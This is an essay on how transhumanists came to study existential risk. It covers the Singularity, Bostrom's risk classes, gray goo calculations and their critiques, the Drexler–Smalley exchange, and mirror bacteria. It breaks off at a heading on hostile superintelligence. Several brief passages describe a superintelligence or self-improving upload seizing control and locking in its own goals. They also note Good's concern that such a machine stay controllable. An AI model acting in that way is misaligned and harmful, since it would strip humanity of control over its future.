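# Gray goo, hostile superintelligence and the founding of existential risk institutes in the transhumanist debate

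## Transhumanism, the Singularity and the meaning of existential risk

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Transhumanists expect this to lead eventually to posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond those of anyone alive today. The movement became organized in California in the late 1980s. Some of its members spent years working out how the technologies they hoped for could kill everyone. One of them, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, coined the term "existential risk".

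The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized it in a 1957 essay as a name for the idea that humanity as a whole could transcend itself. Its current sense has two parts, which Bostrom separated more or less by accident in April 1998. In a mailing list post, *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he used to define transhumanism as "the philosophy that we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, had offered different wording, and Bostrom revised his own to say that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that it is a good thing to use rational methods to overcome biological limits. The first part is a forecast and the second is a value judgement. Conservatives who oppose human enhancement often accept the forecast but reject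 the judgement.

In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) listed ten prospects, including superintelligent machines, vastly longer lives and, seventh, the extinction of intelligent life. He postulated that several of these, or changes just as profound, would become feasible within about seventy years, and called this forecast the Technology Postulate. He wrote that "the risks are as enormous as the potential benefits."

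### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

In the 1970s and 1980s, the people who would later call themselves transhumanists belonged to small, mostly separate groups, each focused on an interest such as cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), life extension or space colonies. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the Extropians with bringing these groups together. Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow put out the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity to improve.

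Extropians had five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order meant voluntary, decentralized coordination. It gave the group a libertarian character, which More later toned down by replacing the principle with "open society".

The Extropians' mailing list probably mattered more than the magazine or the conferences. They started it in 1991, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that grew out of the same circles. Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson were regulars. Bostrom concedes that the quality of posts varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best were well ahead of anything in print.

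The possibility of disaster came up on the list and fit poorly with Extropian principles. In October 1997, in a post titled *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, a subscriber asked whether someone could be an Extropian and also believe that only a worldwide dictatorship was likely to prevent a nanotechnological accident from ending life on Earth. If one careless or malicious person can destroy everything, dynamic optimism cannot solve the problem this poses for spontaneous order.

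A few months later Bostrom, by then at the London School of Economics, and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted an organization that was open to all political views and that universities might take seriously. The mission statement, which Bostrom (1998) posted on 2 February in *Announcement*, included raising public awareness of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies in question.

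The association's founding statement went further. On 27 March, Bostrom (1998) circulated a draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*. Its fifth point said it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibitions prevented the benefits of technology from arriving, and that "it would also be tragic if intelligent life went extinct" through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. The members later revised much of the draft (for instance, "control over nature" became control over one's own life), but the extinction clause appears word for word in the version Bostrom reprinted in 2005. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, had 22 authors, including More and Pearce, so Bostrom was not alone in this concern.

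The 1998 text contained no ranking of the two tragedies and no request for funding. In March 2009 the board of the association, by then renamed Humanity+, adopted a new version, which is reprinted in a later edition of *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. Reducing existential risks comes first in its short list of urgent priorities that should be "heavily funded".

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

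Transhumanists also argued about the Singularity, roughly a point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had talked of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Later writers used the word for at least three distinct claims, which have different implications for existential risk.

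The British statistician I. J. Good gave the first version of the Singularity idea, though he did not use the word. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

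Whether the loop explodes depends on how many further improvements each improvement in intelligence produces. If each leads, on average, to *k* more of about the same size, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the series adds up to 10 and progress gradually stops. If *k* is 1.1, the series has no finite sum, and improvement continues until it reaches some physical limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist from the same circles, compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Good's argument establishes that the loop exists, but not that *k* is above one.

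Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the Singularity its name in this sense. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, called it a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge had noticed this limit on prediction in his own writing. Writers of hard science fiction try to work out what technology will do, and they were running into what he called an opaque wall across the future, because any story set after the arrival of superhuman minds required the author to think like one. He saw four routes to such minds (computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological enhancement) and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's passage with the docility condition, which Bostrom's 2005 history leaves out, and complained that Good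 had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility and added that it might not be the scariest.

The third claim, which the inventor Kurzweil (2005) made in *The Singularity Is Near*, is that technological change is exponential. He argued that people misjudge it because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He gave the example of lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate in 2000.

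The arithmetic can be reconstructed by treating each decade as running at a constant rate, twice that of the decade before. The first decade of the century then yields 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. On the same scheme, a full century's worth arrives in 25 calendar years, which is the figure Kurzweil gives. The calculation assumes that the rate of progress keeps doubling and that "progress" can be measured in some unit. Kurzweil put the Singularity at around 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces that date largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware, together with a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt society.

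Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people were conflating three claims. The modest versions are that change accelerates, that smarter minds would make the future stranger than gadgets alone could, and that intelligence can improve itself. These support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend smoothly to 2099 is predicting what happens after superhuman minds appear, which Vinge's strong claim rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace once much faster minds are doing the research, which contradicts Good's claim.

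Good's claim matters most for the study of extinction because it describes how one system could get far ahead of everyone else. Kurzweil's curves could all hold without any single system taking the lead. Vinge's claim, in its strongest form, undermines predictions of doom as much as predictions of paradise, because if nobody can say anything about the future, nobody can say that it will be fatal.

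### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom based his definition on a general scheme for sorting risks. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Bostrom arranged scope and intensity in a grid and filled five of its cells with familiar examples.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
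|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom counted even a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as "endurable" on the global scale, because humanity could eventually recover. He also used "terminal" broadly. For one person, a terminal outcome could be death or a lifetime in prison, since prison also destroys the person's chance of the life they hoped for. Bostrom's definition applies the same idea to the species: an existential risk is one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

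Probability here means the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It is now clear that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. In his scheme, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, however many people it killed. It would fall under the looser term "global catastrophic risk", which covers serious harm on a world scale whether or not humanity could recover.

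The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, where an existential risk is one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The definition no longer mentions extinction separately, because extinction is the most obvious way to destroy that potential. Ord's other two ways are a collapse of civilization with no recovery and a dystopia with no escape. He includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to, so on either definition a future without *Homo sapiens* is not automatically a catastrophe. The two definitions differ more in the outcomes they draw attention to. Ord's categories concern whether people survive, whether civilization does, and whether that civilization is tolerable, while all of Bostrom's four categories in 2002 except sudden extinction referred to posthumanity.

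### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes.

A bang is the sudden extinction of intelligent life, by accident or on purpose. One of Bostrom's examples is an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear and then kills nearly everyone it infects. He pointed to Australian researchers who had tried to make a contraceptive virus for pest control and instead produced a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones.

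In a crunch, human life continues but humanity never becomes posthuman. For example, civilization might collapse after using up the easily reached coal, oil and ores, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it.

A shriek is a posthuman world that realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagined an "upload", a human mind scanned from a brain and run on a computer. The upload improves its own intelligence faster than anyone can follow, then prevents everyone else from doing the same. The future would reflect one person's preferences, and that person might be nasty.

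In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but gradually loses what people value in it. If colonists race each other through space, for instance, selection will favour those who use all their resources to send out more colonists, until nobody does anything else.

Some risks fall into more than one class. A badly programmed superintelligence is listed twice, as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it builds a future around the wrong goals. A nuclear war could be a bang or a crunch, depending on whether anyone survives.

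Bostrom's scheme combines two ideas that many people would keep separate, that extinction would be a disaster and that failing to reach a posthuman future would be one too. Most readers will accept the first, but the second is much more contentious. One of the risks he lists as "crunches" is technological arrest, in which the transition to posthumanity proves too hard for anyone ever to make. Humanity could survive for a million years, with people living about as well as they do in Denmark now, and Bostrom would still class this as an existential disaster, along with nuclear holocaust.

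Shrieks raise a related difficulty, which Bostrom acknowledged: nobody can say which posthuman worlds are shrieks without first saying what is desirable. He followed the thought somewhere odd. Suppose a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive. Then even a smooth passage to posthumanity eighty years from now would count as a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive today would miss it, barring a breakthrough in life extension or wide use of cryonics. He declined to settle whether a desirable future does have to include them. (Critics have since complained that the whole definition has transhumanist values built into it.)

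Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Including lost potential hardly matters for an engineered plague, which is a disaster on anyone's view. Bostrom also thought crunches much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate anyone's thinking, so his warning (he put the overall chance of existential disaster at 25% or more) does not depend heavily on this contentious part of the definition. It matters much more when somebody proposes to stop a technology permanently. A permanent halt might be justified if the aim is only to avoid extinction, but under Bostrom's definition it could itself be the catastrophe.

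### Why the optimists made the lists

Transhumanists were not the only people writing about the end of humanity. Bertrand Russell worried in 1924 that science would mainly increase people's power to hurt one another, and the philosopher John Leslie published a book on human extinction in 1996, which Bostrom drew on. But transhumanists were early, particularly on technologies that did not yet exist, mainly because they expected those technologies to work. The chemist Richard Smalley thought that molecular assemblers, machines that build things by positioning individual molecules, were impossible, so he had no reason to worry about what they might do. The engineer Eric Drexler thought they were coming. The power to rearrange matter cheaply could be used to remove tumours or to stockpile weapons, and his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* discussed the dangers as well as the promise.

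Transhumanists' hopes also made extinction seem a greater loss. People who expect very long lives and a settled galaxy think extinction would destroy far more than do people who expect the future to resemble the present, and they may hope to see that future in person. Because transhumanists opposed bans on new technology, they also had to answer questions about its dangers. Some took a stern position on superintelligence. A group of bioethicists had proposed treating inheritable genetic modification of humans as a crime against humanity. Bostrom disagreed with them about genetic modification, but wrote in 2005 that the label could apply to anyone who went ahead with a machine capable of destroying the human race without first doing a thorough risk analysis and adding adequate safety features.

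## Gray goo: how self-replicating machines could destroy the biosphere

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) contains the best-known account of how molecular machines could end life on Earth, in a few paragraphs of the chapter "Engines of Destruction". Drexler was discussing replicators, machines that copy themselves using materials around them. He imagined artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time that could still crowd out real plants and cover the ground with inedible foliage. He also wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

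People who followed nanotechnology already called this the gray goo problem. Drexler pointed out that the replicators did not have to be gray or gooey. The name emphasized that a machine could outcompete every living thing for food and space and still be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass.

He argued that such machines were possible by comparing them with computers, which improved when transistors replaced vacuum tubes because transistors were better components. Evolution has confined living things to DNA, RNA and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins), but in his view assemblers could build everything ribosomes can and much more. Replicators based on assemblers could then do whatever organisms do. This argument, which contains no numbers, gives a reason to think that something could outcompete bacteria, but not that anyone would build it by mistake.

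The worry predates Drexler's book. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson described an "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. Dyson warned that using the machine unwisely offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

To consume the biosphere, a self-replicating machine would need several abilities at once. It would have to move, or at least drift, to reach new material after using up what was nearby. It would have to break down wood, leaves, microbes and flesh, which are chemically very different, and turn all of them into usable parts. It would have to carry complete instructions for building itself, since it would receive none from outside, and get energy from sunlight or from what it consumed. It would also have to copy itself, instructions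 included, accurately enough for the copies to work. Bacteria already do most of this, though no bacterium eats everything. A machine that lacked any one of these abilities may still be dangerous, but it could not consume the biosphere, and most later safety proposals involved leaving out at least one of them.

### Two hours, on paper

Fourteen years later, in the spring of 2000, Robert Freitas made the first attempt at a systematic calculation. He was a scientist at Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers. The computer scientist Bill Joy had just called in *Wired* magazine for people to give up the technology. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) proposed "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's ecosystems, as the proper name for gray goo.

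The machines would consume living things for their carbon and energy. Rock contains roughly a thousandth as much carbon by weight and almost no usable energy. Freitas estimated that all living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon and have a total mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. If the machines consisted mainly of diamond-like carbon, the biosphere could supply enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of them.

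He assumed a minimal machine with two molecular arms and a simple computer. It had about 70 million atoms and weighed 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, about as much as the smallest cell that biologists think could survive on its own. An arm like the one Drexler had designed could make around a million placements a second, so the machine could copy itself in about 100 seconds.

If every new part starts building as soon as it exists, the total mass grows as *M* = *M*₀e^(*t*/*τ*), where *M*₀ is the starting mass, *t* is the elapsed time and *τ* is the replication time. Going from one machine to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg requires growth by a factor of about 7 × 10³². The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so this takes about 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds (a little over two hours). If each machine has to be complete before it starts building, the population doubles once per replication time and needs about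 109 doublings, which take three hours.

This kind of arithmetic does not show that replicators could keep doubling. By the same formula, the descendants of one bacterium that divides every twenty minutes, as some of the fastest do, would outweigh the living world in about a day and a half. Bacteria have existed for billions of years without doing this, because they run out of food, they cannot digest most of what surrounds them, and other organisms eat them. The danger from gray goo therefore depends almost entirely on what would slow its replication.

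### Wind, sulphur and heat

The machines would have to travel to reach the biomass they consume. Freitas thought a drifting or weakly flying replicator could move at about the speed of the wind, 10 metres a second, so goo released by accident at a single site would take around a month to cover the planet. An attacker could shorten this by releasing it at many sites. The time falls with the square root of the number of sites, so a million sites spaced evenly over the globe would reduce it to about forty minutes.

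The machines also need more than carbon. Drexler's published designs use eight elements. Sulphur makes up between 3.65% and 7.98% of their weight, but only about 0.2% of a human body, which Freitas used as his sample of living matter. A machine that had to wait for enough sulphur to come along would take between 19 and 41 times as long to copy itself. In the worst case, the two hours become three and a half days. (These were early designs, and an engineer in a hurry would look for one with less sulphur.)

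Freitas estimated that goo would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to exceed plant regrowth. Regrowth would therefore protect the biosphere only from very slow goo.

Freitas treated heat as the main limit on how fast the goo could work. Taking molecules apart and building new ones releases waste heat, so the faster the goo works, the hotter its surroundings get. The water in living things boils at about 100°C, and wood catches fire at a couple of hundred degrees, so goo that worked too fast would destroy its own food. The heat would be detectable well before it reached those temperatures.

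Freitas's calculation treats the Earth as a ball that loses heat only by radiation. Sunlight delivers 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, and the surface settles at 8°C, where it radiates the same amount back into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a surface four degrees warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. To keep the warming to 4°C, the goo can give off no more heat than this. Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that building a kilogram of product releases about 100 megajoules as waste heat. Multiplying that by the whole biomass gives 5 × 10²³ joules for the final doubling. Releasing that much heat at 10¹⁶ watts takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

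Freitas chose 4°C because he thought it was near the smallest warming that climate scientists would notice immediately. Hotter or more efficient goo would finish sooner. The table converts some of his results for the last doubling into everyday units.

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
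| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought 0.1 MJ/kg possible in theory, if nearly every chemical step were reversible. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

The goo would reach the heat limit early. If the machines copied themselves in 100 seconds, with an energy figure of 100 MJ/kg and a temperature ceiling of 27°C, the goo would grow freely for less than two hours, until it weighed about fifty million tonnes, or 0.001% of the world's biomass. After that, each doubling would have to take about twice as long as the last, and the remaining seventeen would take about seven months in total.

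These times are less certain than they appear because they depend on an estimate of the carbon in living things. Freitas took his figure from research published in the 1990s. In 2018 the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo put the total at about 550 billion tonnes, half as much. Halving the carbon barely shortens the exponential phase, since it removes only one of 109 doublings. But waste heat is proportional to the mass, so the 20 months become ten.

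Freitas's estimate of the waste heat also seems too high. He assumed 100 MJ for every kilogram of biomass, although by his own carbon count only about a quarter of that mass would become replicators. His total of 5 × 10²³ joules is five times what burning the entire biosphere would release, by an estimate he gave later in the same paper. Sunlight cannot make up the difference, because he already included all of it as heat in his model. Counting only the mass that becomes replicators, and using the newer biomass figure, shortens the whole process at 4°C of warming to a little over two months.

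### Finney's reply

Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the Extropians' mailing list, responded there in May 2000 with *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly been about generalities, but rejected the conclusion that the problem was manageable.

Finney thought the 20-month scenario was absurd because it assumes that the goo has to stay below the threshold of climate monitoring until it has finished. People would notice the loss of New York even if the global temperature had not yet risen by more than four degrees. Since somebody will notice the goo at some point, an attacker has no reason to design it for perfect concealment.

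He found the seven-month scenario more plausible but thought it depended too much on the figure of 100 MJ/kg. Drexler had given that figure for systems in which saving energy was not a main design aim, but it would be for goo that has to limit its heat. By Freitas's own estimate, green plants use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 MJ/kg, modestly better than a plant, Finney's seven months would fall to about three weeks.

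Freitas had anticipated some of this, arguing that early nanotechnology would be wasteful, and a machine able to digest every kind of living matter especially so. That is a reasonable guess about the first such machine, but it may not hold for later ones. With a more efficient machine and the corrected masses, Finney's estimate falls from three weeks to two or three days. At that speed, wind or a shortage of sulphur could slow the goo as much as heat would.

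Local heating gave Freitas a better argument for early detection than the global average temperature did. Goo would sit on the leaves it was eating, under a layer of still air that conducts heat poorly. He calculated that even if the goo took six months to consume the biosphere, the temperature would differ by about 4°C across one centimetre of air, which satellites could already detect. Much faster goo would start fires.

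But Finney thought stopping the goo would be harder than detecting it, and one of Freitas's other scenarios shows why. "Gray dust" would consist of airborne machines that build themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. Each would copy itself in about 45 minutes. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time it takes to spread, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days, which Freitas took as the point of detection. It would reach full opacity after two days, leaving defenders about three and a half hours to stop it.

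Freitas proposed to clean the air with a net of carbon fibres a nanometre thick. Some 88,000 tonnes of defensive robots would carry the net up from a million sites and draw it down through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. By then the dust would have darkened the sky, but it would also have cut off its own power and stopped growing exponentially, so the net might well catch up with it. Somebody would have to build the robots and put them in place before the attack.

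He suggested an even more ambitious defense against goo that multiplies quietly and then turns destructive all at once. It would use 10²¹ microscopic monitors, enough to enter and inspect every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year. He thought defenders would have the advantage during the quiet phase because they could stockpile machines in advance, their machines would not have to spend effort copying themselves, and breaking a complex machine is easier than building one.

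Finney noticed that this last point reverses the usual argument for gray goo. People had feared the goo because destroying is easier than protecting, but here the protectors were the ones free to be destructive. He also thought the two sides were badly mismatched, since Freitas's defenders could patrol the inside of every cell on the planet while his attackers could not match the energy efficiency of grass. Finney wrote that gray goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" in the time it took to develop such a defence.

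This objection does not depend on the energy figures, because seven months of warning would help very little if people had no defenses to deploy. But Finney did not dispute what may be the most reassuring claim in Freitas's paper, that a replicator able to eat everything would take a long, deliberate effort to build and was highly unlikely to arise by accident alone.

### Rules for replicators

Freitas ended by asking governments for an immediate international moratorium on artificial life in nonbiological hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and copy themselves without supervision. The moratorium would exempt software simulations and biology, which had its own rules. He also wanted infrared satellites to monitor the Earth's surface continuously for unexplained hot spots, perhaps as an extension of the systems NASA was planning for climate research. He called for a long-term research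 programme on defences and, if the technology advanced far enough, direct sampling of land, sea and air.

The Foresight Institute, co-founded by Drexler, drew up guidelines for engineers in 1999 and 2000 with help from Freitas and his Zyvex colleague Ralph Merkle. The guidelines' central requirement was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle describe several ways to meet it. In a "broadcast architecture", the machine stores no plan of itself and follows signals from outside, so it stops when the signals stop. In a "vitamin architecture", it needs an ingredient that does not exist in nature. Designers could also encrypt the instructions so that a single copying error scrambles all of them, which would prevent the machines from evolving.

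They argued that replicators without such safeguards should be illegal everywhere. To deal with criminals and rogue states, they relied on defences like those people already have against disease. They added that humanity has lived with replicators such as yeast, crops and farm animals for thousands of years. That is true, but none of these can digest everything it meets. Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious".

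Safeguards of this kind work well against accidents. They do nothing about a person who leaves them out on purpose.

### Factories instead of swarms

By 2004 Drexler had concluded that free-living replicators were unnecessary. He and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in New York, made this case that June in the paper "Safe exponential manufacturing". Instead, they proposed using a nanofactory, a box about the size of a desktop printer. Inside it, tiny machines fixed in place would join molecules into small blocks and the blocks into larger ones, passing them along on conveyors.

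A nanofactory needs people to supply it with purified chemicals, power and instructions. It cannot move by itself or consume living matter. The individual machines inside it are even less of a threat. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) compared a machine removed from its factory to a light bulb removed from its socket. Nanofactories could still make more nanofactories, so production could grow exponentially, but only as long as people kept installing and supplying them.

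Phoenix and Drexler wrote that someone could build a dangerous replicator, though "with great difficulty and little incentive", and that governments could and should prohibit it. They were more concerned about weapons that do not copy themselves, which a nanofactory could make in large numbers. Such weapons would be easier to design than gray goo, and armies would pay for them. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the runaway scenario "an obsolete distraction" and regretted using such a catchy name for it. He suggested that the name "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention.

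Drexler's views had changed less, and earlier, than the headlines suggested. In 1986 he had already written more about governments than about accidents. He thought states might use replicators for a kind of programmable germ warfare, and he noted that destroying the world with bombs would take large amounts of rare isotopes, while a single replicating speck of common elements would be enough. He did drop the idea that manufacturing would rely on tiny self-replicating machines, but he had done so by 1992, when his technical book *Nanosystems* described desktop-scale factories instead.

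The argument from incentives holds for companies and most armies, since a weapon that consumes everything would also kill its owner, but it does not hold for someone who wants everyone dead. It also leaves open how much easier nanofactories would make it for such a person to build a replicator. A machine that can build almost anything might be able to build the replicator's parts, so much would depend on whether manufacturers could restrict what the factories made.

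In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) blamed popular culture for much of the trouble. He recalled that the original book had described sensibly designed replicators as harmless, because they would need specially prepared materials. Novels, films and games then turned them into "nanobots" that inevitably ate the world. This is partly fair, although the image of the biosphere turning to dust in days was his own. In his account, the nanobot image embarrassed researchers working on coatings and small particles, and molecular manufacturing became taboo in American nanotechnology policy for about a decade.

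### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, the chemist who thought assemblers were impossible, taught at Rice University and had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-like carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley made two objections to the idea of an assembler that puts atoms in place one by one. The first, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that the assembler would need to control every atom near the reaction, and there is no room for that many manipulators. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, so the atom would bond to the manipulator and not come off.

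Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, which would then react through ordinary chemistry. Atoms inside a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes also build things with great precision without fingers.

Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and so cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things have never produced a crystal of silicon, steel or aluminium. He argued that an assembler using enzymes would be limited to "the meat and bone of biology", and that if it did not use them, Drexler needed to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded everyone for centuries.

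Drexler answered that his machines would use no enzymes. In what he called machine-phase chemistry, conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, rather than random motion in a liquid. The arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they are supposed to meet. Chemists can already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without living cells, and he thought that controlling the position of molecules would let them combine such materials in complex devices.

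Smalley was not persuaded, and wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce some reaction, but usually not the one you want. He compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He accepted that some reactions might work reliably this way, but he expected very few to.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. The length of the list is an empirical question, and neither man had the evidence to settle it. Mechanical chemistry might well be able to make diamond but not all the parts of a machine that makes diamond, and replication needs every part. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006 and reached a similar view. In a passage that Drexler quotes, it found that error rates, speeds and efficiencies could be "calculated in theory, but not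 predicted with confidence", and it called for experiments.

Twenty years later, the experiments have not produced an assembler. Researchers have been able to move single atoms on a surface with a scanning probe since about 1990, and they can fold DNA into precise shapes containing millions of atoms. As of late 2026, nobody has built a nanofactory or any nonbiological machine that copies itself from raw materials, so diamond-based gray goo remains theoretical.

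Smalley conceded that one kind of replicator was possible, since living things already replicate. He wrote that a nanobot that had to be a "water-based life-form" would have a long list of vulnerabilities. Since 2024 biologists have worried about an artificial life-form that would lack some of these vulnerabilities.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA and RNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Its internal chemistry would work just as well, but other organisms' enzymes and immune receptors, which recognize molecules by their shape, would often fail to bind to its molecules.

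In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Several of them had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that their own 299-page analysis changed their minds. Mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences in people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that prey on bacteria and many other predators. The scientists wrote, in a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024), that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

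Freitas used "green goo" in 2000 for a limited, biological version of the scenario, and parts of Drexler's passage fit mirror bacteria well. Drexler's artificial plants would have covered the world with foliage that nothing could eat. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the Indian microbiologist Deepa Agashe raised the related example of photoautotrophs, bacteria that live on light and carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide has no handedness, so mirror photoautotrophs could feed themselves as easily as natural ones, but many of the organisms that normally eat such bacteria could not digest them.

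In other ways the two dangers are nearly opposites. Gray goo is frightening because it can eat everything, whereas most mirror bacteria could eat less than ordinary bacteria do, since many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because so little could eat or kill them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that the lack of predators might let mirror populations grow despite the food shortage, and that someone could engineer them to use natural nutrients. They would multiply at the pace of bacteria, over days and months, and would give off no unusual heat, so Freitas's infrared satellites would not detect them. They would also mutate and evolve, which the Foresight guidelines tried to prevent in machines.

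Smalley's objection does not apply here, because ordinary bacteria show that the chemistry works. Nobody has ever observed a mirror bacterium, though, so its behavior remains uncertain. According to the Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on kz24.news, British government science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also hinder some of the ways in which bacteria infect cells.

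In 2024 the *Science* group estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* also says that making one is not yet technically feasible, and Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, still called it hypothetical in July. The Straits Times warned, however, that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing it closer. The estimate of a decade is still much firmer than any for diamond replicators, because biologists can list most of the steps needed to make a mirror bacterium.

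The scientists want to ban mirror bacteria but still allow mirror-image molecules to be made. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body is slow to break them down, and they cannot reproduce on their own. Phoenix and Drexler likewise defended nanofactories but wanted to prohibit free-living replicators. The main difference is that the biologists are acting before anyone has a commercial or military stake in what they want to ban. According to The Biologist, the scientists who issued the warning do not believe that any researchers are now actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

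Discussion has since moved to governments. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board issued its own warning in 2026, and specialists in synthetic biology, biosafety and regulation met in Singapore that September. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, above all China, to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. It advises against secrecy as unworkable and destabilizing, and against arrangements that include only allies, because these could set off the race they are meant to prevent.

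## Superintelligence with goals hostile or indifferent to people

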